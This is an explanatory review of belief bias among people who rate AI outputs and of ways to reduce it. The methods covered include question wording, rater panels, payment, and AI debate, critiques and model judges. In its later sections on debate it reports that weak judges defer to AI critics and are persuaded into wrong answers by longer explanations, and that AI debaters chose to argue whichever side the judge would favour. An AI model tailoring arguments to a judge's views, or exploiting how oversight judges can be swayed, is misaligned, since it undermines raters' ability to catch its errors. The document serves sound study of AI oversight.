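Twenty people debated with LFTutor and with an ordinary chatbot instructed to act as a teacher. The researchers used two statements from US presidential debates that participants had judged logically valid, so the tutor was challenging arguments they accepted. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated LFTutor 4.15 for helpfulness and 4.20 for asking for evidence, compared with 3.35 and 2.65 for the chatbot.

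These ratings show that participants preferred the tutor, but people's impressions of a lesson may not reflect what they learned. The reported results don't include a test of whether participants became better at spotting fallacies in new arguments.

The tutor's firmness could also be a problem. The researchers treat giving way to the learner as a fault, and LFTutor gave way less often than the chatbot. Firmness makes sense if the statement is fallacious. But experts often disagree about fallacies in everyday arguments, and a learner who correctly explains why a statement is reasonable would still face a tutor designed not to give way. Learners might conclude that every political argument is suspect.

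A trial can miss this kind of general suspicion if it tests people only on bad arguments. Suppose raters flag 60% of fallacious answers and 20% of sound ones before training, and 80% and 40% afterwards. If a hit is a flag on a fallacious answer and a false alarm is a flag on a sound one, their sensitivity is:

Before: d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.20) = 0.25 + 0.84 ≈ 1.09

After: d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.40) = 0.84 + 0.25 ≈ 1.09

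The raters catch many more fallacies but are no better at telling them from sound arguments. This does more harm when most answers are sound. In a batch of 100 answers with 10 fallacious ones, they would catch 8 instead of 6, but would wrongly flag 36 sound answers instead of 18. Inoculation games, which have players practise common manipulation techniques so that they recognise them later, need to be checked for the same problem, as does any course that shows people only bad examples.

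### From the training room to rating work

None of these trials tested people who rate AI outputs for a living. For the training to help them, a lesson about choosing evidence would have to carry over to judging someone else's argument. It would also have to work on convictions, which people care about more than how honey affects a cake. Making raters more open-minded in general may not be a substitute, since Stanovich and Toplak found that open-minded thinkers show no less myside bias.

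The business students also made only one important decision, which they had to explain, whereas a rater may judge dozens of answers in a day without explaining any. Considering the opposite takes effort each time, and raters may stop doing it once the training is no longer recent.

A rating company could test whether training reduces motivated reasoning more rigorously than Sellier and colleagues were able to. It could randomly choose which raters train first and, some weeks later, mix arguments of known validity into everyone's ordinary work without announcing it. As in trials of logic lessons, some of the valid arguments would need conclusions the raters reject, so that raters who had become more suspicious of all arguments weren't mistaken for raters who had become less one-sided.

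## Experiments on task instructions and rater panels

Instead of training its raters, a rating team can reword the question, change what raters see, pay them differently or combine their answers in another way. Most of these changes cost far less than a training course, but researchers have tested few of them on arguments where belief and logic conflict.

### Wording the question

Macchi and colleagues attribute their logic students' poor results to habits from ordinary conversation. Someone who hears two remarks about things that fade, followed by "all roses are flowers", will normally agree, because the statement is true and agreeing keeps the conversation going. If this explanation is right, a clearer question should help even people who have never studied logic.

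Their results fit this idea. With the plain question, students who had taken the logic course did only 6 percentage points better than the others on the invalid roses argument. Among students without the course, the share who answered correctly was 62 points higher when the question included "necessarily". When the question included "following the criteria of Logic", the share was 37 points higher for untrained students and 57 points higher for trained ones, presumably because the phrase helps more if you know the criteria.

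The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the new wording. The students who saw the plain question came from an earlier experiment and had judged two arguments, while those who saw the new wording judged one. The researchers also tried the new wording only on an invalid argument, so a student who took "necessarily" as a hint to say no would have scored as well as one who checked the logic. A team that copies the wording should also test it on valid arguments, especially ones with unbelievable conclusions.

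Similar wording has failed in other experiments. Evans and colleagues had already told the Plymouth students to say "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed, though "necessarily" was in the instructions and not in the question. In *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*, Lambell, Evans and Handley (1999) gave the same materials to 80 students, explaining that a logical conclusion has to be true if the premises are and that the "yes" button meant the conclusion must follow. The students still accepted 70% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The problems about police dogs are harder than the one about roses, so clear wording may mainly help people who can find the flaw once they know to look for one.

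Rewording costs almost nothing, but "necessarily" only suits answers that claim certainty.

### Separate questions for truth and validity

A rater who is asked only about an answer's logic may give it a low score because they think its conclusion is false. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* describes research by Gal and Rucker on this habit. For example, a diner who is angry about the service may give the food a low score because nobody asked about the service. A second question, on whether the conclusion is true, would let raters express their disagreement separately. Yair and Schaffner (2022), in *Response Decoupling and Partisans' Evaluations of Politicians' Transgressions*, tested the same idea in politics by letting people rate a politician's performance and misconduct separately.

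In reasoning experiments, researchers have asked participants to judge logic and belief separately, though usually for different arguments. In *When fast logic meets slow belief*, the word "LOGIC" or "BELIEF" appeared in red above each problem. "LOGIC" meant that participants had to assume the premises were true and judge whether the argument was valid, while "BELIEF" meant that they had to judge whether the conclusion fitted what they knew about the world.

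People find it hard to judge logic and believability separately. In the second experiment by Ghasemi and colleagues, belief shifted judgments of logic by about 43 percentage points. The reverse effect was larger. When students judged only believability, they were 65 points more likely to endorse conclusions of valid arguments and tempting fallacies than conclusions of the other invalid arguments. Much of this effect came from matching words, since it was also large when none of the arguments was valid.

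Those students answered one question per argument, so they could not record their disagreement separately. The closest evidence from rating work is discouraging, because Hosking and colleagues' raters had a separate box for each type of error and still marked answers as more contradictory when the only fault was that the answer belonged to another prompt. Asking two questions takes little extra time and produces a more informative record, but nobody has tested whether it reduces belief bias. A trial would randomly assign raters to answer one question or two about the same conflict items.

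### Changing what raters see

If loaded words cause raters' errors, a team could replace them with made-up ones. The invalid argument about whales would become "Every glorp breathes air. Mips breathe air. So mips are glorps." The logic is unchanged, and a rater can't already have an opinion about mips.

The case for using neutral terms comes from experiments that compare believable and unbelievable conclusions with neutral ones. In three experiments, *Necessity, possibility and belief* found that people rejected unbelievable conclusions markedly more often than abstract or neutral ones, and accepted believable ones somewhat more often. Lambell and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which only the unbelievable conclusions differed reliably from neutral ones. Neutral terms should therefore help people accept valid arguments for conclusions they find unbelievable. They are less certain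 to help people reject invalid arguments for believable conclusions, and accepting those is the more worrying error when most AI answers sound plausible.

Replacing an argument's content words with neutral terms has not been tested on AI outputs. It would be awkward for long answers, because someone would have to rewrite each one without changing its logic. Everyday arguments also leave out premises that readers fill in from what they know. "Whales have mammary glands, so they are mammals" is easy to follow, but "mips have flibs, so they are glorps" is impossible to assess until someone supplies the missing premise. When raters judge how strong an argument is, neutral terms would prevent them from using knowledge they ought to use.

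Hiding only the conclusion is simpler. Lambell and colleagues tested a mild version of this by randomly assigning students to see either the premises or the conclusion first. These are the percentages of arguments the students accepted.

| Shown first | Valid, believable | Invalid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | 89% | 78% | 69% | 35% |
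| Conclusion | 59% | 63% | 50% | 23% |

Students distinguished valid from invalid arguments better when they read the premises before the conclusion. They accepted valid arguments 23 percentage points more often than invalid ones in that order, but only 11 points more often when the conclusion came first. When the conclusion came first and was believable, they accepted slightly more invalid arguments than valid ones (d′ of about −0.1, compared with 0.45 when the premises came first). They also took longer with the conclusion first, at 19 seconds per problem instead of 16.

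The order of the premises and conclusion didn't reliably change the influence of belief. Students accepted believable conclusions 31 points more often than unbelievable ones when the premises came first, and 25 points more often when the conclusion came first. Showing the conclusion three seconds after the premises also made little difference. The gap was 29 points with the delay and 34 without it, in groups of about 20 students.

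Chatbots often state their answer first and then justify it. Moving the answer to the end might help raters follow the reasoning, but it probably wouldn't stop them favouring conclusions they like. Removing the conclusion and asking raters what follows from the premises wouldn't fully eliminate this bias. Lambell and colleagues cite work by Oakhill and Johnson-Laird in which beliefs also influenced the conclusions people drew for themselves.

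Hiding who wrote a text has better support. Nahar and colleagues found that raters scored fallacies much lower when they had no label than when the same fallacies were labelled as human-written. Leaving off the label takes no extra work, though raters may guess the source from the style. But the experiment used neutral topics, so it gives no reason to expect that hiding the source would reduce belief bias.

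### Judging one step at a time

A rater who judges each step separately has less reason to think about the final conclusion. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 step labels, after filtering, on 75,000 mathematics solutions written by a language model. The method's main drawback is that raters must make about 11 judgments per solution instead of one.

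Lightman and colleagues weren't studying belief bias, and the way they chose solutions limits what their data can show about it. They mostly collected labels on solutions with wrong final answers, choosing those that their reward model scored highest. This is a good way to find convincing mistakes, but it yields fewer solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps, which are the natural conflict items in mathematics.

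Second, before the main phase, labellers had to pass a screening test by matching the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of 30 questions, which means at least 23. A labeller who judged entirely by belief, and so got every conflict item wrong and every other item right, would pass if the test had no more than seven conflict items.

Step labelling doesn't always hide the conclusion from annotators. For *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators read the standard solution alongside the model's and looked for the first significant error. The standard solution helped them recognise wrong results, but it also let them see when the model's final answer was right. Every step after the first error counts as incorrect, even if it follows from the step before. If a solution says that 7 × 8 is 54 and then adds 6 to get 60, the addition is valid but is labelled incorrect, like the multiplication. A model trained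 on these labels learns a mixture of truth and validity.

*ToolComp* (2025) comes closer to hiding the conclusion. An annotator approves or corrects each step before the model writes the next, so there is no final answer yet to agree with. However, the annotator may still expect a particular answer, and is judging whether the step is a reasonable move towards it rather than whether the step follows logically. Correcting a step also takes much longer than approving it. The method looks promising for reducing belief bias but is untested for that purpose.

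Splitting up an answer also doesn't guarantee a clear question. The developers of *PRO-Step* (2026), a method for training models that search for information, had a language model label each step and compared its labels with those of a more advanced model. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.82 on steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 on reasoning steps. The labellers had to decide whether a reasoning step contributed new and useful information, which is a matter of taste in a way that validity isn't. (Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, so the low figure is rough.)

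A computer can sometimes replace the human rater for mathematical proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to produce 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs without human annotation. Lean's checks don't depend on whether a theorem seems likely to be true. A model trained on these labels judged proofs better than one trained in the same way on PRM800K. PRM800K's human labels cover solutions with short final answers rather than proofs, so this result isn't evidence that those labels were biased. The method works only for reasoning that can be put into formal language, which rules out most of what people ask chatbots.

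### Answering before seeing the model's answer

Raters could write down their own answer to a question before reading the model's. The model's conclusion then can't shape their first opinion, and a disagreement might prompt them to read its reasoning more carefully. But this could also make their judgments less accurate, since people who have committed to an answer may want to defend it.

This design also lacks a direct test on validity. The nearest evidence comes from Deans-Browne and Singmann, who found no apparent difference between stating political beliefs before rating arguments and stating them afterward. That suggests answering first would neither cause much bias nor remove it.

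The better reason to ask raters for their own view beforehand is that a team can't measure belief bias without it. Asking adds little work for a quick question of fact, but it could double the work for a hard problem, and a rater who has no view will only be guessing.

### Payment and accountability

Partisan bias shrinks when people are paid for correct answers about economic statistics, according to a researcher interviewed in PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. He says nobody really understands why. People may lie when they aren't paid, or biased reasoning may affect how they turn what they know into an answer.

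Political scientists call the first possibility expressive responding, meaning that people give an answer they know is wrong because it supports their side. Malka and Adelman explain in *Expressive Survey Responding* that some scholars have taken it as good news for democracy, since people who secretly know the facts can still act on them. A rating team only needs accurate labels, so if payment produces them, it hardly matters whether the rater's private opinion was accurate all along.

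In an experiment, insincere answers can look like bad reasoning. Suppose a rater judges 80% of valid arguments and 30% of invalid ones for their own side to be valid, which gives a d′ of about 1.37. Now suppose that 40% of the time they say "valid" out of loyalty, whatever they think. Their recorded rates rise to 88% and 58%, and d′ falls to 0.97. If payment stops the loyal answers, d′ goes back up even though the rater reasons no better than before.

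Varying when raters learn of a bonus could show whether payment changes how they read an argument or what they report about it. Some raters would learn of the bonus before reading. Others would answer with no bonus on offer, and only after the argument was removed from view would they learn that a correct final answer earns one. If the late offer improves accuracy about as much as the early one, payment is mostly changing what people report. If only the early offer improves accuracy, payment is probably changing how they read.

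Even honest raters may not become more accurate. Reichman University's *Less Partisan but No More Competent* describes research on whether people can tell statements of fact from statements of opinion. People tend to call a statement "fact" if they agree with it and "opinion" if they don't, and the study's title suggests that reducing partisanship did not improve their ability to tell the two apart. If the same were true of ratings of logic, the gap in the criterion would shrink but d′ would not change.

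Payment for accuracy also requires an answer key. Paying raters for agreeing with each other instead would reward the bias. In the Plymouth experiments, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. A rater who spotted the flaw in such an argument would match a randomly chosen colleague 71% of the time by calling it valid, but only 29% of the time by correctly calling it invalid. Paying bonuses only on planted arguments of known validity is safer, provided raters can't distinguish them from the rest.

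Accountability relies instead on raters' concern for their reputation. Raters expect to justify their judgments to someone whose views they don't know, so they can't simply say what that person wants to hear. That makes the design sensible, but its effect on belief-driven error has not been measured, and the evidence on whether giving reasons helps is mixed. In the second Plymouth experiment, 16 students knew they would have to explain each answer to the experimenter and 16 did not. Both groups accepted 63% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Macchi's students had to answer "Why?" after each argument, and almost all of those given the plain question still got the roses argument wrong. Explaining may help more after relevant training, as in the 2009 trial where belief bias disappeared from written justifications but not from rating scales.

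### Screening raters with conflict items

Teams can also choose raters by testing them on arguments in which belief and logic conflict. Berthet describes a test of four pairs of syllogisms. In each pair, logic and belief agree in one syllogism and conflict in the other. Test-takers get a point for bias when they answer the first correctly and the second incorrectly.

This score is useful for studying bias but would be a poor way to select raters. A person who guesses has a one in four chance of a point on each pair, and so averages only one point out of four. A person who accepts every argument gets no points when the arguments in a pair are equally valid. A team therefore also needs to check how often each candidate accepts valid and invalid arguments.

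The test also has to be longer. Suppose candidates must reject at least 6 of 10 invalid arguments whose conclusions they believe. Someone who rejects 29% of such arguments, the Plymouth average, would pass about 4% of the time, compared with about 97% for someone who rejects 80%. Adding ten valid arguments whose conclusions the candidates disbelieve would catch people who pass by rejecting every argument.

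For political topics, the team must first ask candidates what they believe, because an item that conflicts with one person's beliefs can be easy for someone else. Syllogisms alone may not be enough, since Thompson and Evans found that belief bias on formal arguments didn't predict bias on informal ones. No trial has yet shown that raters who pass such a test produce better labels on AI outputs, and a strict test will turn away many applicants.

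### Balancing a panel by belief

When several raters vote, the mix of beliefs on the panel affects the result. At the Plymouth rates, a believer (someone who finds the conclusion believable) has an 89% chance of accepting a valid argument and a 71% chance of accepting an invalid one. For a disbeliever, the chances are 56% for a valid argument and 10% for an invalid one.

If three raters each accept an argument with probability p and vote independently, the majority accepts it with probability p²(3 − 2p). If two raters accept with probability p and the third with probability q, the majority accepts with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)q. The last column assumes that half the arguments are valid.

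| Panel | Accepts a valid argument | Accepts an invalid argument | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One believer | 89% | 71% | 59% |
| Three believers | 97% | 80% | 58% |
| Two believers, one disbeliever | 90% | 55% | 68% |
| One believer, two disbelievers | 75% | 14% | 81% |
| Three disbelievers | 59% | 3% | 78% |
| Two of each, three votes needed to accept | 70% | 10% | 80% |

A panel of three raters who all believe an argument's conclusion is no more accurate than one such rater. The panel rejects fewer valid arguments but accepts more invalid ones, and a panel of nine believers would accept an invalid argument 91% of the time. Adding one rater who disbelieves the conclusion helps more than adding any number of believers.

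Panels can't be filled with disbelievers on political questions, because nobody disbelieves every conclusion. A panel with two left-wing raters and one right-wing rater would accept 55% of invalid arguments for left-wing conclusions and 14% of those for right-wing ones. A panel with two raters from each side, requiring three votes to accept an argument, would accept 10% of invalid arguments for either side's conclusions. However, it needs a fourth rater and would reject 30% of the valid arguments. If the team sent tied arguments to a specialist instead of rejecting them, the specialist would review about 37% of the batch.

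These figures rest on generous assumptions. The Plymouth rates compare believable conclusions with unbelievable ones, rather than two groups of people reading the same conclusion. Gampa and colleagues found much smaller partisan differences in their later studies, so balancing political raters would probably help less. A real batch may also contain far more valid than invalid arguments, which would favour the more lenient panels.

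The votes may not be independent either, because some invalid arguments probably fool nearly everyone who likes the conclusion. In the extreme case, all believers would accept the same 71% of invalid arguments. A panel of three believers would then accept 71%, instead of the 80% expected if they voted independently, and adding more believers would change nothing. A mixed panel of two believers and one disbeliever would also accept 71%, up from 55%, because the two believers would always vote together. Balanced panels look promising in these calculations but still need a trial with conflict items.

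### Voting and discussion

Raters who disagree could also discuss their answers. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) tested this with 239 Argentine students. About half judged eight syllogisms alone, and the rest worked in groups of three to five that had to agree on each answer. The last column applies the formula for three independent votes to the individual rates.

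| Argument | Accepted by individuals | Accepted by groups | Three independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 84% | 95% | 93% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 53% | 69% | 54% |
| Invalid, believable | 39% | 51% | 34% |

Discussion helped people recognize valid arguments with absurd conclusions, which voting would hardly have done. But groups were worse than individuals at rejecting invalid arguments with believable conclusions, where voting should have helped slightly. Overall, belief influenced groups and individuals about equally. Massolo and colleagues suggest that when everyone likes the conclusion, each person looks for a situation in which it would be true, and a group is more likely to find one.

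The statistics make the harm look more certain than it is, because the analysis treats the 120 group members as separate cases although each group gave one shared answer, and there can't have been more than 40 groups. In a second study, 115 students judged the arguments alone, then in groups, then alone again. Groups again did slightly worse on the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When the students worked alone again, they had improved only on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

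The researchers didn't group people by their beliefs, and nearly everyone would have found the same conclusions believable. A group that includes someone who rejects the conclusion might search harder for the flaw. Until someone tests that, a team that wants raters to discuss their answers should record each rater's vote beforehand, so it can see which answers changed and whether raters judged the planted arguments more or less accurately after the discussion.

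## Experiments on AI assistance for raters

When everyone on a panel likes a conclusion, they may all fail to look for flaws in the reasoning. A language model can argue the other side of almost any question, so researchers have tried giving raters AI help, such as a debate between two AI advisers, a critique of the answer, or a list of points to look up. Raters must then judge this help too, and they may accept it as uncritically as the original answer.

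Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Recchia and colleagues explain that it works only if true arguments are systematically more persuasive to the judge than false ones. They describe studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges reached the right answer more often after a debate than after consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer. In those studies, the consultancy adviser argued for the right answer only half the time, which affects how far the results apply to ordinary rating work.

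### Debate on disputed claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The judges worked either with two AI advisers who argued opposite sides or with a single adviser.

Judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In an earlier version of the paper, final accuracy on the COVID-19 claims was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy, so the 4-point gain was presumably on the climate claims. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate.

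On COVID-19 claims, debate raised accuracy by up to 15.2 points among mainstream judges, but by only 4.7 points among sceptics who had started out wrong. The published abstract reports both as benefits, but the text of the earlier version reports the sceptics' gain as non-significant (p = 0.2). If that figure comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the data are compatible with effects ranging from a loss of 2 or 3 points to a gain of about 12.

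The sceptics' result is more informative about belief bias. Mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 are mostly accurate, so mainstream judges can often improve by moving further in the direction they already leaned, while sceptics usually have to give up a belief to improve. Debate clearly helped mainstream judges, but it is uncertain whether it helped sceptics.

### Deferring to a model that is usually right

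Using an adviser that is wrong half the time lets researchers test judges equally on good and bad advice. But people who rate real AI outputs generally know that the system is right more often than not. Recchia and colleagues investigated whether this knowledge weakens raters' scrutiny.

In an influential 2022 study by Bowman and others, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues checked the transcripts to see whether this was because people cross-examined the model and caught its mistakes. On factual exam questions, people did best when they didn't talk to the model at all, and they took an average of 4.5 turns in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one.

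People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, so the transcripts don't prove that talking did harm. But they are consistent with a simple strategy in which people give their own answer if they know it and otherwise accept the model's.

Suppose a person thinks they know the answer to 40% of a set of four-option questions, and is right about 90% of those. If they guess at the rest, they score:

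0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 51%

Now give them a model that is right 60% of the time on every kind of question, and let them accept its answer whenever they would have guessed:

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 72%

The pair is more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even though the person never assessed the model's reasoning. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy scores 93%, slightly worse than the model alone. The person catches none of the model's errors on the questions they can't answer.

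In Bowman's other task, people had five minutes to answer questions about stories too long to read in that time. They would rarely have known the answers already, so the strategy would have helped little, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between a conversation's length and its success.

They then ran a preliminary experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5, using two-option questions that most people could not answer unaided. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it scored 69%, which was reliably worse. A second group, who could also read short AI-written arguments for each answer, scored 73%, which wasn't reliably different from the model alone. Reading both sides may have helped a little, but each person answered only four questions, so the 4-point gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

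### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to each answer 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right, then read an answer from GPT-4 and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools and gave a final estimate.

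The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always correct. It was right on 36 of the 48 problems (75%). About half the participants also received six questions for each problem, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

The guided participants got 73% right and the others got 74%. Each participant did about 16 hours of research, but accepting every GPT-4 answer without any research would have scored 75%. Judging by the printed averages and their spread, the guidance could have changed accuracy by anything from a drop of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 1. The guided group did significantly worse in the first of two waves of participants, but not in the second.

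The research stage made people more confident in the right answers overall, roughly doubling the odds they gave those answers. However, most of the right answers were GPT-4's, so people could achieve this just by becoming surer of GPT-4. When the model was wrong, their confidence in its answer also rose, though by less. The guidance made this slightly worse, because guided participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right but just as far towards it when it was wrong.

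Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. Participants' written explanations fit this account. Many became more confident when their research found nothing that contradicted the AI. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed" the AI's answer, so the AI had to be right.

It can be reasonable to become more confident after a search finds nothing. But if people weigh what they find correctly, their average confidence in wrong answers should fall. Suppose that research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Finding no contradiction should multiply the odds that the answer is right by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Finding one should multiply them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so the average change for wrong answers is:

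0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.25 ≈ 0.24 − 0.55 = −0.31

The result is negative whenever the two percentages differ. The increase in the experiment therefore suggests that people overrated their own searches, treating their failure to find a contradiction as strong support even though they were unlikely to find one.

Other explanations are possible. Participants may have trusted GPT-4 too little at first, then deferred to it because of its track record when they ran out of ideas. One participant reported having no choice but to lean towards the AI's answer because the AI was usually right. All the participants did the research, so the experiment can't separate the effect of searching from the effect of answering the same question again. GPT-4 also got only 12 questions wrong, and these may have been unusually misleading.

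### Why the two results differ

Debate improved accuracy in one study, while research guidance made no difference in the other. Part of the explanation may be how often the lone adviser was right. Let π be the share of questions on which the adviser is right, s the share of right advice that a rater accepts, and w the share of wrong advice that they accept. The rater's accuracy is then:

πs + (1 − π)(1 − w)

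Suppose a rater accepts 85% of correct advice and 65% of incorrect advice. The table compares this rater with someone who always trusts the adviser, and with a debate judge who is right 70% of the time whichever side is correct.

| | Adviser right 50% of the time | Adviser right 75% of the time | Adviser right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater with one adviser | 60% | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| Always trusting the adviser | 50% | 75% | 95% |
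| Judge of a debate | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The figures in the first row are close to the 60.0% that Rahman's judges scored with consultancy and the 73% to 74% that Recchia's participants scored. Neither study measured these acceptance rates, so the calculation shows only that equally gullible raters could have produced both results. The debate judge does better than the rater with one adviser when the adviser is right half the time, but slightly worse when the adviser is right three quarters of the time.

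Debate may still be useful with a good model. In a batch of 1,000 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time, 50 are wrong. The rater with one adviser rejects about 18 of these, and the debate judge rejects 35. The debate judge also rejects more right answers, 285 compared with about 143, but is better overall at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a d′ (the signal detection measure of this ability) of about 1.05 compared with 0.65. Whether debate is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with the work of a second check.

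The studies also differed in what people saw. Rahman's debate judges heard a case against each answer, whereas consider-the-opposite training asks people to think of one themselves. In Recchia's main experiment, participants heard only GPT-4's side and had to find the other side online, in fields they mostly knew nothing about. A non-expert can probably follow a dispute about COVID-19 more easily than one about Lojban grammar.

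The participants in the two studies also held different kinds of beliefs. Rahman chose judges for their views on the subject, whereas most of Recchia's participants would have had no views on the surgical questions until they read the model's answer. They believed instead that the model was usually right. Advice from a second model might help with that kind of belief, but only if raters don't think the second model is usually right as well.

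In open consultancy, an AI adviser argues for the answer it would actually give. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which an oversight method beat open consultancy. They stress that their methods were simple and that stronger ones, such as a full debate, may work better.

Both studies measured whether people reached the correct answer to a factual question. Someone can reach the correct answer after accepting an invalid argument, or miss it even after noticing that an argument is invalid. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether AI help makes raters better judges of logic.

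### Questions and critiques

Most of the questions GPT-4 wrote to guide people in the freelancer experiment weren't much use. For each of the 12 problems the model had got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked an expert which of the six questions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Every problem had at least one such question, but on average only 39% of the questions qualified, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. People who followed the list could easily have spent most of their 20 minutes on questions that were unlikely to help.

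The same model wrote the wrong answer and the questions for checking it, so if it had misunderstood a rule of evidence, that could have affected both.

A question about an inference might suit judgments of validity better. For the argument that whales are mammals because they breathe air, the question could be "Can you think of an animal that breathes air but isn't a mammal?" A rater who thinks of crocodiles has found a counterexample. But to write this question, the model must first detect the doubtful step, and it could then point out the problem directly.

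In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critiques with language models as the judges instead of people. One model proposed a solution to a programming, mathematics or logic problem. A second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons, and the two then exchanged rebuttals. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer defend its solution without a critic, a setup similar to open consultancy.

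The table shows how many percentage points the debate version added. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected.

| Problems | Debating model / judge | Change in accuracy | Change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +10.9 | +13.1 |
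| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 | +6.3 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 | +5.8 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +0.6 | −0.7 |

The first five gains are statistically reliable and the last three are not. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions without rejecting more right ones, so they became better at telling the two apart, not just stricter. The benefit also occurred with proposers that were right more than half the time, the situation in which human raters with AI guidance gained nothing.

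The write-up's main measure was macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that always agreed with a proposer who was right 60.8% of the time would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it would never identify a wrong solution. (*When does debate help a weak judge?* gives 0.378 as the actual score for one Opus comparison, but its results table gives 0.615.) A commenter worried that macro-F1 could favour debate merely because debate made judges disagree with the proposer more often. The gains in accuracy largely address this concern, since random disagreement with a proposer who is usually right would lower accuracy.

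The same commenter also objected that this isn't really debate. The critic could agree with the proposer, so the set-up resembles a grader with an assistant and doesn't test whether a judge can cope with a model that is trying to persuade them of something false. That matters for the theory of debate, but less to a rating team, which would probably want an honest assistant anyway.

The judges also relied heavily on the critic, which is more worrying for a rating team. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop may be because the critic made its mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably often just agreeing with the critic, even though it was told to check the solution for itself. Recchia's participants did much the same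 with GPT-4.

Judges did about as well when they saw only the proposed solution and the critic's first statement as when they also saw rebuttals. This would be convenient for human raters, because a single critique is much quicker to read than a debate. When there was no critic, further explanations from the proposer sometimes made judges perform worse. In all three mathematics comparisons, their macro-F1 was 0.07 to 0.11 lower with these explanations than with the solution alone. After reading transcripts, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the longer explanations often persuaded weaker judges to agree with wrong solutions.

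The order of speeches can also matter. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, which used questions without an objectively right answer, found that models had a significant advantage when they argued second. When the proposer and critic both spoke in a round, Elasky and colleagues always showed the judge the critic's speech second, which may have made the critic more influential.

In the same experiments on subjective questions, the AI debaters could choose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge. They tended to choose the side the judge would favour, even though the researchers had designed the judge to disagree with the view each debater had stated beforehand. If a rating team let its AI advisers choose their sides, both might argue for what the rater already believed. The team should assign the sides, as researchers do in standard debate experiments.

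### Handing the judgment to a model

If people mostly follow the AI adviser, human judges may be unnecessary. Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges on the disputed claims. Those with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without a persona.

The AI judges may not have been better at weighing arguments. People have written so much about COVID-19 and climate change that a model may have learned in training which claims are true. That helps it judge facts, but it can also make the model look much better at judging logic than it is.

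Suppose a model evaluates the reasoning in 1,000 answers, all with true premises. It correctly identifies each conclusion as true or false, then approves the reasoning if the conclusion is true and rejects it if the conclusion is false. 900 answers have true conclusions, but 90 of those contain an invalid inference. The other 100 have false conclusions, so their reasoning must be invalid. The model is right about 910 of the 1,000 answers, but it approves all 90 invalid arguments for true conclusions. A model with more factual knowledge would do no better on these conflict items if it used the same rule.

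Models can also have the biases that companies hope to avoid by using them in place of people. Recchia and colleagues cite five papers that observed confirmation bias in language models and recommend considering it in any study that uses models as judges. In Nahar's experiment, models were no better overall than people at telling sound comments from fallacious ones.

Belief bias is easier to test for in a model than in a person. A team can give the model arguments with the same form but different content, each in a new session so that it can't see its earlier verdicts. If the verdict repeatedly changes with the content, the model isn't judging form alone. With people, researchers need separate groups or enough time between versions for participants to forget the earlier one.

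Personas with opposing beliefs could be a cheap way to create a balanced panel, and they may partly explain why Rahman's AI judges did so well. But personas that all run on one model may miss the same flaws. Elasky and colleagues raise a similar concern about their experiments, in which the judge and the critic always came from the same model family. A panel of unrelated models would be safer, though models trained on similar text may still share mistaken beliefs.
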